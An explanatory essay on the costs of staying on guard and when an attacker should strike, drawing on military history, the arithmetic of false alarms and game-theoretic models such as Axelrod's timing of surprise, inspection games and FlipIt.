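# The costs of staying on guard and the attacker's choice of when to strike

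## Why waiting can cost the defender more than the attacker

On 9 November 1939 the Dutch government canceled all military leave and called about 40,000 soldiers back to their barracks, because it expected Germany to attack on the 12th. The defense minister ordered more than 5,000 hectares flooded in front of the Grebbe Line, a defensive line in the center of the country. About 2,000 people had to leave their homes, according to *Alle verloven in Nederland ingetrokken* ("All leave in the Netherlands canceled"), and the state bought their cattle.

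No attack came. The warning had come from Hans Oster, a colonel in German military intelligence, through the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. It was accurate when he sent it, according to The Spectator (1955), but bad weather and the objections of some German commanders then delayed the invasion. Oster went on to warn the Dutch repeatedly, according to KVBK, a Dutch society for military studies. Germany invaded on 10 May 1940. German planners had not settled on that date before 7 May, according to an article in APuZ (1955), a German periodical, so no earlier warning could have given it. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, a 1987 monograph that draws on 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, wrote that the repeated and seemingly false warnings had led to disbelief, and that neither the Dutch nor the French readied their forces for the day of the invasion.

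For six months the Dutch had to be ready every day, while Germany had to be ready only on the day it chose to attack. An attacker has this timing advantage when it can choose when to strike and the defender must always be ready. Air-defense crews, border guards and corporate network security teams all face some version of it. Software can now do much of the watching without tiring. That may end the advantage, or it may only shift the difficulty to the people who must decide how to respond to a warning.

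Waiting is hard on attackers too. An army massed at a border needs food and fuel, and a plan that many people know may leak. Grabo notes that commanders have moved the date of an operation solely because the enemy might have learned it. But if the defender does not intend to strike first, the attacker can rest its forces between planned dates at little risk, while the defender is exposed whenever it rests.

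### What a long watch costs

Money is the easiest cost to count. *Taiwan says has spent almost $900 million scrambling against China this year* (Inquirer News, 2020) reported that Taiwan's defense minister told parliament in October 2020 that the air force had scrambled against Chinese aircraft 2,972 times that year, at a cost of T$25.5 billion, or $886 million. That is roughly $300,000 per scramble. The figure leaves out what China spends on its own flights, but China decides how often to fly. Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, reported more than 5,400 sorties in 2025 and then only 1,334 in the first half of 2026, less than half as many as a year earlier. Taiwan has to budget for either pace. Staying on guard also takes time from other work. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modeled an analyst's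 decision to warn and assigned a fixed cost to every warning, true or false, giving lost training as their example.

Waiting also wears out people and equipment. Taiwanese air force officials told the South China Morning Post that the rapid increase in Chinese sorties had disrupted a maintenance budget that they usually plan two years ahead. People wear out faster than aircraft, because an observer gets worse at detecting rare signals as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement). Wear over years is harder to establish. In Focus Taiwan's *Analyst warns Air Force may be losing more pilots to early retirement* (2026), a military analyst said a sharp rise in early-exit penalties might mean that more pilots are leaving. The defense ministry explained the pilot shortage in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan Air Force pilots could serve longer under proposal* (2026) by saying that many experienced pilots go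 to civilian airlines, so the shortage cannot be attributed to scrambling alone.

High readiness also makes accidents more likely, because crews fly more, handle live weapons more, and have less time to check whether a signal is real. A mobilization can frighten the other side. Grabo warned that it might deter an attack but might equally trigger a preemptive strike, or start a series of reactions that ends in a war neither side wanted.

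The last cost is loss of trust. The cry-wolf effect occurs when people stop believing a source because no attack followed its earlier warnings. In the American town of Carnation, where an emergency siren has repeatedly sounded without cause, one resident told the reporter of Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that she would now wait and try to find out whether the danger was real. She is only one person, and she describes a delay rather than a refusal to act, but a delay may be all an attacker needs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) repeats lore from the security trade that the time to get past an ordinary burglar alarm is during the working day, when false alarms have made the staff lax. Unlike the money spent on a false alarm, lost trust makes the next warning less useful, and an attacker can cause it deliberately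 with feints and planted rumors.

### Surprise about time, place and method

An attack can surprise the defender by its place, method or timing. The timing advantage involves only the last of these, so it would remain even if the defender knew exactly where and how the attack would come, as the owner of a shop with one door more or less does.

A country can foresee a war for five years and still be unready when it starts. The historian Wouter Linmans rejects the old view that World War II took the Netherlands by surprise. From 1935 on, all the major Dutch parties wanted to invest in the military, according to Leiden University's *The Netherlands did see World War II coming* (2021). Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that planners who count on knowing what will happen, when and how are relying on information that intelligence seldom provides.

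Grabo considers timing among the hardest aspects of an attack to predict, because preparations do not advance steadily toward a visible end. Combat units may be in place long before their supplies are, which prompts a warning too early. Commanders postpone for weather or late reinforcements, and political leaders hold back the order while they negotiate. CIA's *Strategic Warning* adds that an army can almost never hide its major deployments entirely but can often hide the final preparations, and that even a defender who detects them may have very little time to respond. The defender therefore usually gets a long, vague warning followed by a short, precise one or none at all, and bears the expense of readiness throughout the vague period.

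Routine activity makes that period even longer. *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026) reports officials' view that constant Chinese operations blur the line between peace and war and leave Taiwan's forces less time to respond. But visible deployments limit the attacker's advantage, since a defender can relax somewhat while no army is massing, whereas a burglar or computer intruder gives no such sign.

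### Hits, misses and false alarms

*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) sets out the four possible outcomes of a warning system for weather hazards, two in which the system is right and two in which it is wrong. These outcomes apply directly to attacks. Let C be the cost of mobilizing and L the loss that an attack inflicts on an unprepared defender, and suppose that mobilizing prevents the whole loss.

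| | Attack comes | No attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, defender mobilizes | Hit: cost C | False alarm: cost C |
| No warning, defender does nothing | Miss: loss L | Correct rejection: no cost |

How often each outcome occurs depends partly on how well the observer can tell an attack from everything else, and partly on the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the observer demands before giving a warning. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the performance of tank crews, stresses that these are separate. A guard may miss an intruder because the shape in the dark was too faint, or because the guard saw it but did not think it worth a call. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, so the observer can reduce both misses and false alarms only by getting better at telling attacks from everything else.

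Even very good discrimination gives poor-looking results when attacks are rare. Suppose that one case in 10,000 is a real attack, where a case might be a radar track, a login or a day at the border. The detector has a hit rate of 99%, so it gives a warning for 99 of every 100 attacks, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it also gives a warning for one in every 100 harmless cases. Now take a million cases:

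- 100 are attacks, and the detector gives a warning for 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector gives a warning for 9,999 of them.
- Of 10,098 warnings in all, 99 are real, or one in 102.

This result comes mainly from the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real attacks. Detecting every attack would barely help, since only one warning in 101 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that to one in 11. "False-alarm rate" here means the share of harmless cases that set off a warning, but some writers use it for the share of warnings that turn out to be false, which is 99% in this example.

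Axelsson introduced the same figures with a medical test and then turned to computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Axelsson assumed these inputs rather than measuring them. He also believed, but did not show, that a low share of real alerts would quickly teach the person on duty to ignore them all. The arithmetic does not depend on that belief and is the same whether a person or an AI system is watching.

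### When a warning justifies mobilizing

A warning that is probably false may still deserve a response. If p is the probability of attack, doing nothing costs pL on average and mobilizing costs C. The defender should therefore mobilize when p is greater than C/L. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule.

With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 2%. A defender who acts exactly at the threshold has 49 false alarms for each real attack and still breaks even, because 50 mobilizations cost 50 and avert a loss of 50. Most warnings that pass the threshold will exceed it, so the expected ratio is lower than 49 to one, which is the highest the rule allows. A sound policy can therefore produce many false alarms, and a defender in this position who has never had one has probably set the threshold too high. Grabo made the same point about Pearl Harbor: commanders would probably have dispersed the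 fleet if they had judged in early December 1941 that Japan was even 10% likely to attack it.

The rule does not justify mobilizing at every warning, though. A single warning from the detector described above raises the probability of attack from 0.01% to just under 1%, which is below the 2% threshold. Over a million cases, a defender who never mobilized would lose 5,000. One who mobilized at every warning would spend 10,098 and lose another 50 to the one missed attack, for a total about twice the loss from doing nothing. If the detector's false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the total would fall to about 1,150. A second warning from an equally good, independent source would also justify mobilizing, since it would raise the probability to nearly 50%. Real sources are seldom fully independent, and Blum and Paté-Cornell built their model partly to handle dependent signals. In their model, the analyst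 can also wait for more evidence but risks responding too late.

Minimizing average loss may be the wrong goal for a defender who could not survive one large loss. Stephenson worked through a month of daily forecasts with a one-in-30 chance of a damaging event each day and a cost-loss ratio of one in ten. The policy with the lowest average loss had a false-alarm rate of 8%, compared with 23% for the policy that best limited very bad months.

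The cost-loss rule assumes that mobilizing prevents the entire loss. If mobilizing saves only half of L, the threshold doubles, to 4% in the example. If the forces need three days and the warning gives them one, mobilizing may save very little. Israel's regular army went on high alert the day before the attack of October 1973 but was still too weak to hold, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*.

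The rule also assumes that false alarms do not change later behavior, but they often do. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns dollar values to the fable. Answering a call costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and the three sheep at risk are worth $600. The boy should therefore call out whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even if up to 90% of his calls prove false. In the fable, however, the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

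Roulston and Smith then let the villagers' response weaken as false alarms became more common. In their simplest version, where forecasts of every probability are equally common and the cost of responding is small relative to the loss, the best warning threshold rises to about 58%. The boy keeps the villagers' trust by staying silent when a wolf is 50% likely, so some wolves come without a warning. Adjusting the threshold also helps least where a guard most needs it. It saved less than 5% of the expected cost when confident warnings were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith acknowledged that how quickly real people stop responding was poorly understood.

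Unlike a storm, an attacker can wait until the defender stands down. The probability of attack therefore depends on the defender's readiness, which the simple rule leaves out. Deterrence can also make a correct warning look false afterward, because mobilizing may persuade the attacker to call off the attack.

Better watching would not remove all of these difficulties. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures of attack warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, and less from analysts' failure to detect the relevant facts. Leaders have some reason to hesitate because, as The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out, a leader who acts on a warning that proves wrong faces visible consequences that others can blame on that decision. If Betts is right, a tireless AI monitor would address the smaller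 part of the problem in war, though perhaps a larger part in computer security, where there are too many cases for people to watch.

How much an attacker gains by waiting in practice depends on quantities that the arithmetic takes as given, and several kinds of evidence can help estimate them. Mathematical models show when waiting helps the attacker, given assumptions about what each side can see. Laboratory experiments measure how people's attention changes during a watch, though the volunteers face no enemy. Military and nuclear history includes real decisions made in fear, but the cases are few, and historians have studied the failures most. Records of cyberattacks are far more numerous but omit the attacks that nobody noticed. The most direct evidence on monitoring without fatigue comes from security operations centers, the teams that monitor an organization's computer systems and respond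 to attacks, and from tests of AI systems on the same work.

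## Models of when an attacker should strike

Most means of surprise become less effective with use. A government that acts on a decoded message may reveal that it has broken the code, and a double agent who passes on one important lie may never fool the enemy again. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) treated such cases, along with new weapons and sudden changes in standard procedure, as a single problem of when to risk a resource and when to save it for something more important. He concluded that the owner should set a threshold, holding the resource back while little is at stake and using it on the first occasion important enough to justify losing it.

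### The dice game

Axelrod illustrated the choice of when to strike with a die, whose roll sets the stakes, and gave the average winnings for each stopping rule. The following game rules reproduce his figures exactly, although others would too. On each roll, the player can either use the resource, which wins twice the number shown in dollars and ends the game, or hold back, pay the number shown in dollars, and roll again.

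| Use the resource on a roll of | Average prize | Average paid while waiting | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | $7 | $0 | $7 |
| 2 or more | $8 | $0.20 | $7.80 |
| 3 or more | $9 | $0.75 | $8.25 |
| 4 or more | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| 5 or more | $11 | $5 | $6 |
| 6 only | $12 | $15 | −$3 |

Waiting for a three or more is best. On a roll of two, using the resource pays $4, while holding back costs $2 and leaves a game worth $8.25, for a net $6.25. On a roll of three, using it pays $6 and holding back is worth only $5.25. A player who waits for a six wins the largest prize but first loses about $3 on each of an average of five other rolls.

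Axelrod proved that a threshold rule is optimal for this type of model. In more general models, where current conditions affect later ones, the best rule may take a different form. The calculation also maximizes average winnings and leaves out the chance that a player will run out of money while waiting, so an attacker with small reserves should be less patient than the table suggests.

### Stealth and persistence

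Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to computer attacks. Many cyber weapons rely on a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. An attacker may lose such a weapon by using it, because the victim investigates, or may lose it while it sits unused, because someone else finds the flaw and fixes it. The model has a separate number for each risk:

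- s is the stakes this year. The attacker knows them, but knows only the odds for future years.
- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the attacker uses the weapon.
- q is the probability that s is at least T in a given year.
- G is the average gain from using the weapon when the stakes reach T.
- S is stealth, the probability that the weapon will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
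- P is persistence, the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now.
- w is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received a year from now.
- V is the expected value of owning the weapon.

In a year when the attacker strikes, the weapon yields G and survives with probability S. In a year when the attacker waits, it yields nothing and survives with probability P. Therefore

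V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

and solving for V gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

This matches the published equation, in which Axelrod and Iliev write q as Pr(s ≥ T) and G as G(T).

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. If the attacker strikes when the stakes are 3 or more, q is 2/3 and G is 4.5, so the numerator is 3. The denominator is 1 − 0.72 + 0.24, or 0.52, so V is 5.77, which matches the published value. No other threshold gives a higher V. An attacker who struck every year, whatever the stakes, would get 5.47, so waiting for stakes of 3 or more adds only about 5%.

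Waiting helps an attacker more when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, which Axelrod and Iliev consider typical of international affairs. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same equation gives a best threshold of 8, and waiting adds 24%.

In the equation, using the weapon lowers its chance of survival from P to S, which reduces its expected future value by w(P − S)V. The attacker should strike only when the stakes exceed that amount. In the first example it is 2.08, so the attacker waits when the stakes are 2 and strikes when they are 3. High persistence raises this threshold and high stealth lowers it. A defender can make the weapon less valuable by patching flaws faster or by getting better at detecting attacks after they happen. Faster patching reduces persistence and so pushes attackers to strike sooner, while better detection reduces stealth and so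 gives them a reason to save their weapons for higher stakes.

### What waiting costs the attacker

Persistence depends on the chances that a researcher will find the flaw, the target will replace the software, or an informer will leak the plan. Axelrod and Iliev cite a count of flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Over three years, independent finders rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of them, which would put persistence close to 1. But a weapon can be lost in other ways, and the rate of rediscovery depends on how many people are looking. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market in zero-day exploits to attract more searchers, which would lower persistence and lead attackers to strike sooner.

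Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that how quickly a cyberweapon decays depends on the attacker and the defender as well as on the weapon's technical features. Smeets adds that decay may explain why states deploy cyberweapons less than espionage tools. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, attackers use a short-lived weapon sooner, so decay would have to limit deployment in some other way, perhaps by leaving states without a working weapon when they have reason to use one.

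An attacker with an army massed at a border pays for supplies each day, as the dice player pays for each roll, and each day gives the defender another chance to notice the army. If the army cannot stay assembled past a certain date, its persistence drops to zero on that date and the commander must attack or send it home.

These drawbacks can eliminate any benefit from waiting. With stakes from 1 to 6 and the same discount factor, an attacker whose weapon will certainly not survive use should strike at the first opportunity if persistence is below about 32%. If stealth is half of persistence, the cutoff is about 49%. Waiting is also pointless when every occasion is equally good, which Axelrod and Iliev say may be true for thieves with stolen credit card numbers. An attacker with no reason to wait still has part of the timing advantage, because the defender does not know when the attacker will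 acquire a weapon and so must be ready every day.

If the risk of losing a resource is constant per year, Axelrod notes, waiting for the next important event is riskier in peacetime than in war, because such events are further apart. That gives the owner a reason to use the resource in peacetime, for instance to mislead a rival about which defenses to buy. Defenders can sometimes also change the stakes. Axelrod suggested that treaties divide a troop withdrawal or disarmament plan into stages of roughly equal importance, so that no single stage is worth a betrayal.

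### When the defender grows less suspicious

In Axelrod's models, attackers wait for the stakes to rise, but attackers may also wait for the defender to relax. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith 2024) models a spy who may or may not be reading a target's messages. The target can send false messages to mislead a possible listener, at a cost c for each one. A listening spy can either act on a message, which reveals that it is listening, or behave like a spy who hears nothing. Each round in which the spy does not act makes the target less suspicious and more honest, which makes the next message more tempting to exploit.

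The spy will therefore wait only so long before acting. Once the target believes the probability that a spy is listening is c or less, the target always tells the truth and a listening spy always acts. Suppose the target initially puts this probability at 50% and c is 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the most harm the spy's action can do to the target in a round. The limits that Bils and colleagues derive imply that the probability will fall below 10% after at most six quiet rounds. The spy may also strike in any earlier round, so a few quiet rounds are weak evidence of safety.

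A predator that loses nothing by waiting can be more patient. In Noor and Payró's *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (2026), such a predator can choose to approach its prey only when natural forest noise covers its steps, and put off the attack indefinitely. This works only if the prey's initial estimate of the danger is no higher than the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of vigilance divided by the loss from capture. If the cost is a tenth of the loss, the cutoff is 10%. When the prey is more suspicious, in the cases Noor and Payró analyze, the predator must either make extra noise, which produces telltale streaks, or risk an attack sooner.

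The paper's business example is LVMH, a luxury group that tried to take over the fashion house Hermès by buying 4.9% of its shares at a time, just under the 5% at which French law required disclosure. The attempt failed because Hermès noticed how little of its stock was being traded. The model doesn't include this kind of clue, since its predator can add noise but cannot cause a suspicious silence.

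### Overconfidence and better observation

Axelrod warned that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large, and the threshold rule helps explain why. An opponent who saves a resource for a five or a six behaves predictably on every lower roll, so the defender builds a record of correct predictions from occasions when the opponent had no reason to deceive. Axelrod and Iliev make the same point about computer networks, where a quiet period may mean only that the attacker is waiting for higher stakes.

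Evidence on forecasters' confidence does not clearly support Axelrod's warning. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* cites studies that found underconfidence in strategic intelligence forecasts. But those studies concern analysts, whereas Axelrod was writing about leaders, and an average over many forecasts could hide overconfidence in the few that matter most.

Axelrod also warned that surprise and deception may become easier as observation technology improves. He lists sudden changes in standard procedure among the means of surprise, which suggests how this could happen. A defender with good satellites learns an opponent's routines in detail and comes to rely on them, so the opponent gains more by breaking the routine once. Suppose better satellites halve the opponent's chance of a successful deception, but the defender then lowers its guard so far that a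 successful deception does three times the damage. The expected damage from surprise rises by half. The defender may still be better off overall, because a lower guard saves money every day.

This reasoning is weaker where the attacker cannot fake the evidence. If no army can attack without filling its forward fuel depots, clearer pictures of the depots help the defender. And if hostile and peaceful states hold identical routine exercises each spring, a careful defender would not relax after watching one, because even a perfect view would not reveal which kind of state was holding it. Better observation therefore helps the attacker only if the defender relies too heavily on signs that the attacker controls, or knowingly accepts a larger loss in return for spending less on readiness.

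### Objections and real cases

An attacker can apply a threshold only if it can measure the stakes. Paulson and Griffin object in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that Axelrod and Iliev define stakes too vaguely to be useful, and that in a polarized government every situation seems high-stakes. They add that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's, and that the model has no explicit term for losses, such as the diplomatic harm when Germany discovered the alleged bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

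In their own model, Paulson and Griffin drop the threshold and look for the best date to strike. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should strike at once or never. They also simulated gains that rose or fell at random over ten periods. Small changes usually favored waiting until the end, and large ones favored striking early. But they picked the best date in each run after seeing how the gains had turned out, which a real attacker can't do.

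Axelrod and Iliev also consider a single rational attacker and leave two-sided conflict to later work. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines whether two rational players could make war more likely because each fears what the other fears. The dice game leaves out the danger of waiting when the enemy might strike first. Axelrod also assumes that the stakes do not depend on the attacker's choice, but a state that starts a war, as Egypt did in 1973, creates the occasion by choosing the date. Other games also let the defender choose how often to check.

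Axelrod and Iliev compared their model with four cases and found that three fit. Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four zero-day exploits and so probably had low persistence. It also had good stealth, avoiding detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high, so under the model it was best used immediately. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had poor stealth, and Axelrod and Iliev attribute its haste to the high stakes. They suggest that China spied on American companies when little was at stake because it expected its tools to have low persistence or, against careless targets, high stealth.

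These matches are weak evidence, because Axelrod and Iliev judged the stakes, stealth and persistence after the event and partly from the behavior they wanted to explain. Paulson and Griffin's reanalysis of the same cases has a similar problem. For Stuxnet they set stealth at 0.8 and persistence at 0.2, which would mean that using the worm made it last longer.

The fourth case did not fit the model. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, which are used in electronics and cars. China supplied 97% of world exports of these materials. Japan released the captain within three days, and importers began investing in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China should have saved such a persistent but conspicuous weapon for a more important dispute. But if a mismatch is taken to show that the attacker made a mistake,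 no case can count against the model. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, when importers still depended on them heavily, so it had not used up the weapon in 2010.

Cases of deliberate waiting are just as hard to document. Axelrod cites the writer Anthony Cave Brown's claim that Britain let the German air raid on Coventry succeed in order to protect its codebreaking, but notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute it. A fair test of the models would require estimating the stealth and persistence of many weapons in advance, including those their owners never used.

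## Models of how often a defender should check

Axelrod's threshold rule specifies when an attacker should strike a defender whose habits are fixed. But real defenders can change how often they look for attacks, and attackers can adjust in turn. Models of this contest differ mainly in what each side can see and in how long an attack or a response takes.

### The inspection game

In the simplest model, the inspection game, a defender decides whether to check and an attacker decides whether to attack, and neither knows what the other has chosen. The defender loses c by checking, which stops any attack. If the attacker attacks and there is no check, the defender loses L and the attacker gains g. If there is a check, the attacker loses f, which might be a fine or the loss of valuable tools.

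| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Defender pays c, attacker pays f | Defender pays c |
| No check | Defender loses L, attacker gains g | No cost to either |

If the defender always checked, the attacker would stay away. The defender would then have no reason to keep checking, and once it stopped, the attacker would return. The game has a single equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), more general versions behave the same way, with some checking and some violation always remaining.

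Let x be the probability of a check and y the probability of an attack. Checking costs c and not checking costs yL on average, so the defender is indifferent when

y = c/L.

An attack gains g with probability 1 − x and costs f with probability x, so the attacker is indifferent when (1 − x)g = xf, which gives

x = g/(g + f).

This attack probability is the threshold from the cost-loss rule. Attackers in this model respond to the defender, and they attack more often until the probability reaches that threshold.

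Suppose c = 1, L = 100, g = 10 and f = 30. The attacker attacks 1% of the time and the defender checks 25% of the time. On average, the defender spends 0.25 per round on checks and loses 0.75 to attacks it did not check for, a total of 1.

If the cost of a check falls to 0.1, attacks fall to 0.1%, but the defender still checks 25% of the time, because that figure depends only on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. If attacks continued at 1%, the defender would want to check every time. Attackers would then be caught so often that they would cut back until attacks were so rare that a check was barely worth making, even at the lower cost. The defender's average cost falls to 0.1 per round.

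If the penalty f rises from 30 to 90, the defender checks only 10% of the time, but attacks stay at 1% and the defender's average cost stays at 1. The savings on checks exactly equal the extra losses from missed attacks. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, challenge this result by dropping the assumption that people calculate their best strategy. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy others who have done better, and chance eventually eliminates either crime or honesty. Crime is more likely to disappear under high or very light penalties than under moderate ones.

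When inspectors are extremely scarce, the penalty no longer matters in these simulations. Crime dies out if it starts above the equilibrium rate and takes over if it starts below. Cheaper checks lower that rate, so they should make it easier for crime to die out. But these outcomes depend on players changing their behavior only by copying others. Once every inspector has stopped inspecting, there is no one still inspecting to copy, whereas a real organization can decide to start inspecting again.

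The standard equilibrium also assumes the defender cannot make a binding promise. Attacks continue because both sides know the defender would stop checking if the attacks stopped. If the defender could commit to checking 26% of the time and convince the attacker of this, the attacker would expect to lose 0.4 per attack and would stay away. The defender would then lose 0.26 per round instead of 1.

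*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as visits remain, but someone who can count the visits will know when the last one is over. Software that selects cases at random may be preferred because it helps a defender keep to such a schedule, when a manager who has seen no attacks for a year will be tempted to cut back.

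### Checks that miss attacks

These results assume that every check catches the attack in front of it. Suppose instead that a check catches an attack with probability d, and that a missed attack does its full damage. The attacker is now indifferent when xd = g/(g + f), so the defender must check with probability

x = g/[d(g + f)].

With the numbers above and d = 50%, the defender must check half the time. The attack rate also doubles, from 1% to 2%, because each check prevents only half as much loss.

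If d is below g/(g + f), the formula gives a probability above 100%, so no amount of checking can deter the attacker. In the example the cutoff is 25%. With d = 20%, an attacker who faces a check every time still gains an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per attack, so it always attacks. The defender should still check every time, because a check costs 1 and prevents an average loss of 20, but the defender still loses an average of 81 per round. Cutting the cost of a check to 0.1 reduces that loss only to 80.1.

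Cheap checks can help here if the defender combines several that miss different attacks. Two independent checks that each catch 20% of attacks together catch 36%, which is enough to deter the attacker. Running the same program twice on the same records would add little, because it would probably miss the same attacks both times.

The cutoff also rises as the penalty falls. If an attacker faces no penalty when caught, perhaps because they are in a country that will not extradite them, then f = 0 and the cutoff is 100%. Only a perfect check would deter such an attacker, unless the attempt itself takes money or effort.

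### FlipIt

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, model attackers who pay for each attempt. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password-protected account. The attacker takes control by stealing the password and the defender regains it by changing the password. Each move has a cost, and neither player can see who is in control without making a move. A player's payoff is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moves.

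In the basic version, each player moves at fixed intervals but starts at a random moment, so neither knows where the other is in its cycle. Suppose the defender resets the password D times a week at a cost of m per reset, and the attacker steals it A times a week at a cost of n per theft. Costs are in weeks of control, so a reset with m = 0.1 costs as much as losing the account for a tenth of a week. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, a theft occurs between two given resets with probability A/D, and on average it comes halfway through the interval. The attacker therefore has control for A/(2D) of the time, and the payoffs are

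defender: 1 − A/(2D) − mD

attacker: A/(2D) − nA.

The attacker's payoff equals A times (1/(2D) − n). If the term in parentheses is positive, the attacker should move more often, and if it is negative, the attacker should quit. Equilibrium therefore requires the term to be zero, so D = 1/(2n). The defender's best rate satisfies A/(2D²) = m, so A = m/(2n²). Van Dijk and colleagues prove that these are the equilibrium rates when the defender's moves cost less than the attacker's. If the defender's moves cost more, the roles are reversed.

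| Cost per reset | Cost per theft | Resets per week | Thefts per week | Defender's time in control | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 25 | 12.5 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | 5 | 10% | 0 |

The first two rows show the same pattern as the inspection game. When a reset costs a tenth as much, the defender resets just as often, and the attacker steals a tenth as often. The published formula for the defender's payoff, 1 − m/n, gives the same values, 0.50 and 0.95.

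In the third row, both sides' costs are a tenth of those in the first row. Each side moves ten times as often, and the defender is no better off than in the first row. In the fourth row, only the attacker's costs have fallen, and the defender has control just 10% of the time and spends all that it gains on resets. The outcome therefore depends on the ratio of the two costs. If AI lowers the costs of break-ins and defense at the same rate, this model predicts no benefit to the defender.

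Commitment also helps the defender in FlipIt. If the attacker knows that the defender will reset slightly more than 2.5 times a week, the attacker would lose on average from each theft, and so quits. With the costs in the first row, the defender's payoff rises from 0.50 to nearly 0.75. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to lower the cost of their moves and to move often. They saw great promise in virtual machines, which an administrator can rebuild from a clean copy much more easily than a physical computer.

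### Attackers who learn the schedule

A regular schedule works in basic FlipIt only because the attacker cannot tell when the last reset was. In practice an attacker can often find out, for instance by trying a stolen password repeatedly until it stops working. An attacker who knows the time of one reset and the interval between resets can steal each new password immediately after the change. With 2.5 resets a week and the costs in the first row, the attacker pays 0.5 a week and has control almost all the time, so the defender gets almost nothing for the 0.25 a week it pays for resets.

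The defender can still make this attacker quit by resetting so often that even a perfectly timed theft is not worthwhile. A theft immediately after a reset gives the attacker control for 1/D weeks, so the attacker quits when D is greater than 1/n. That threshold is five resets a week in the example, twice the rate needed against an attacker who does not know the schedule.

A defender who cannot make five resets a week can make the intervals between them random. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution, the chance of a reset in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was, so knowing when it happened doesn't help the attacker. If the defender averages 2.5 resets a week this way, then by the published formulas the attacker's best reply is a theft every 0.67 weeks, and the defender has control 52% of the time.

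With this kind of randomness, driving the attacker out still takes five resets a week. Some of the random intervals are very short, and a reset right after another one adds little protection. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender did better by waiting a fixed minimum time after each reset, plus a random delay. At the cost ratio in the first row, this raised the defender's payoff from 0.50 to 0.72 and still drove the attacker out. Their reported settings imply about 2.8 resets a week. They did not establish which random schedule is best.

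An attacker can learn to exploit a regular schedule without knowing in advance that it is regular. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) tested a program that began with no information about its opponent and learned by trial and error. Against a regular opponent, it learned to move immediately after each of the opponent's moves. It earned 5% to 50% more than an older method that knew the distribution of the opponent's intervals from the start.

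In *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, Nochenson and Grossklags (2013) recruited 310 Americans online to play six 20-second rounds each against a computer that moved at a fixed interval of one to five seconds, with bonuses based on the players' scores. Players improved with practice, although older players improved less, and how much they knew about the computer's strategy affected their results. Nochenson and Grossklags expected that in longer games people would nearly always learn to move just after the computer, but they did not test this. Results from a 20-second game are weak evidence about an intruder who can watch a network for months. The computer never used random intervals, so the experiment did not test how well those work against people.

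Despite this weakness, regular schedules remain common. Farhang and Grossklags (2017) point out in *When to Invest in Security?* that administrators can plan around them more easily, and large software companies such as Oracle have released security updates at regular intervals. Modelers also like them for their simplicity. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to the game, still starts from periodic play, partly because this gives simple payoff formulas.

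### Patrols that the attacker can watch

Guards on patrol face the same difficulty, since an attacker may be able to see them pass. Suppose an attack takes 30 minutes, a guard passes once an hour on average, and any guard who passes during an attack will notice it. If the guards pass exactly on the hour, an attacker who starts as one leaves will always succeed.

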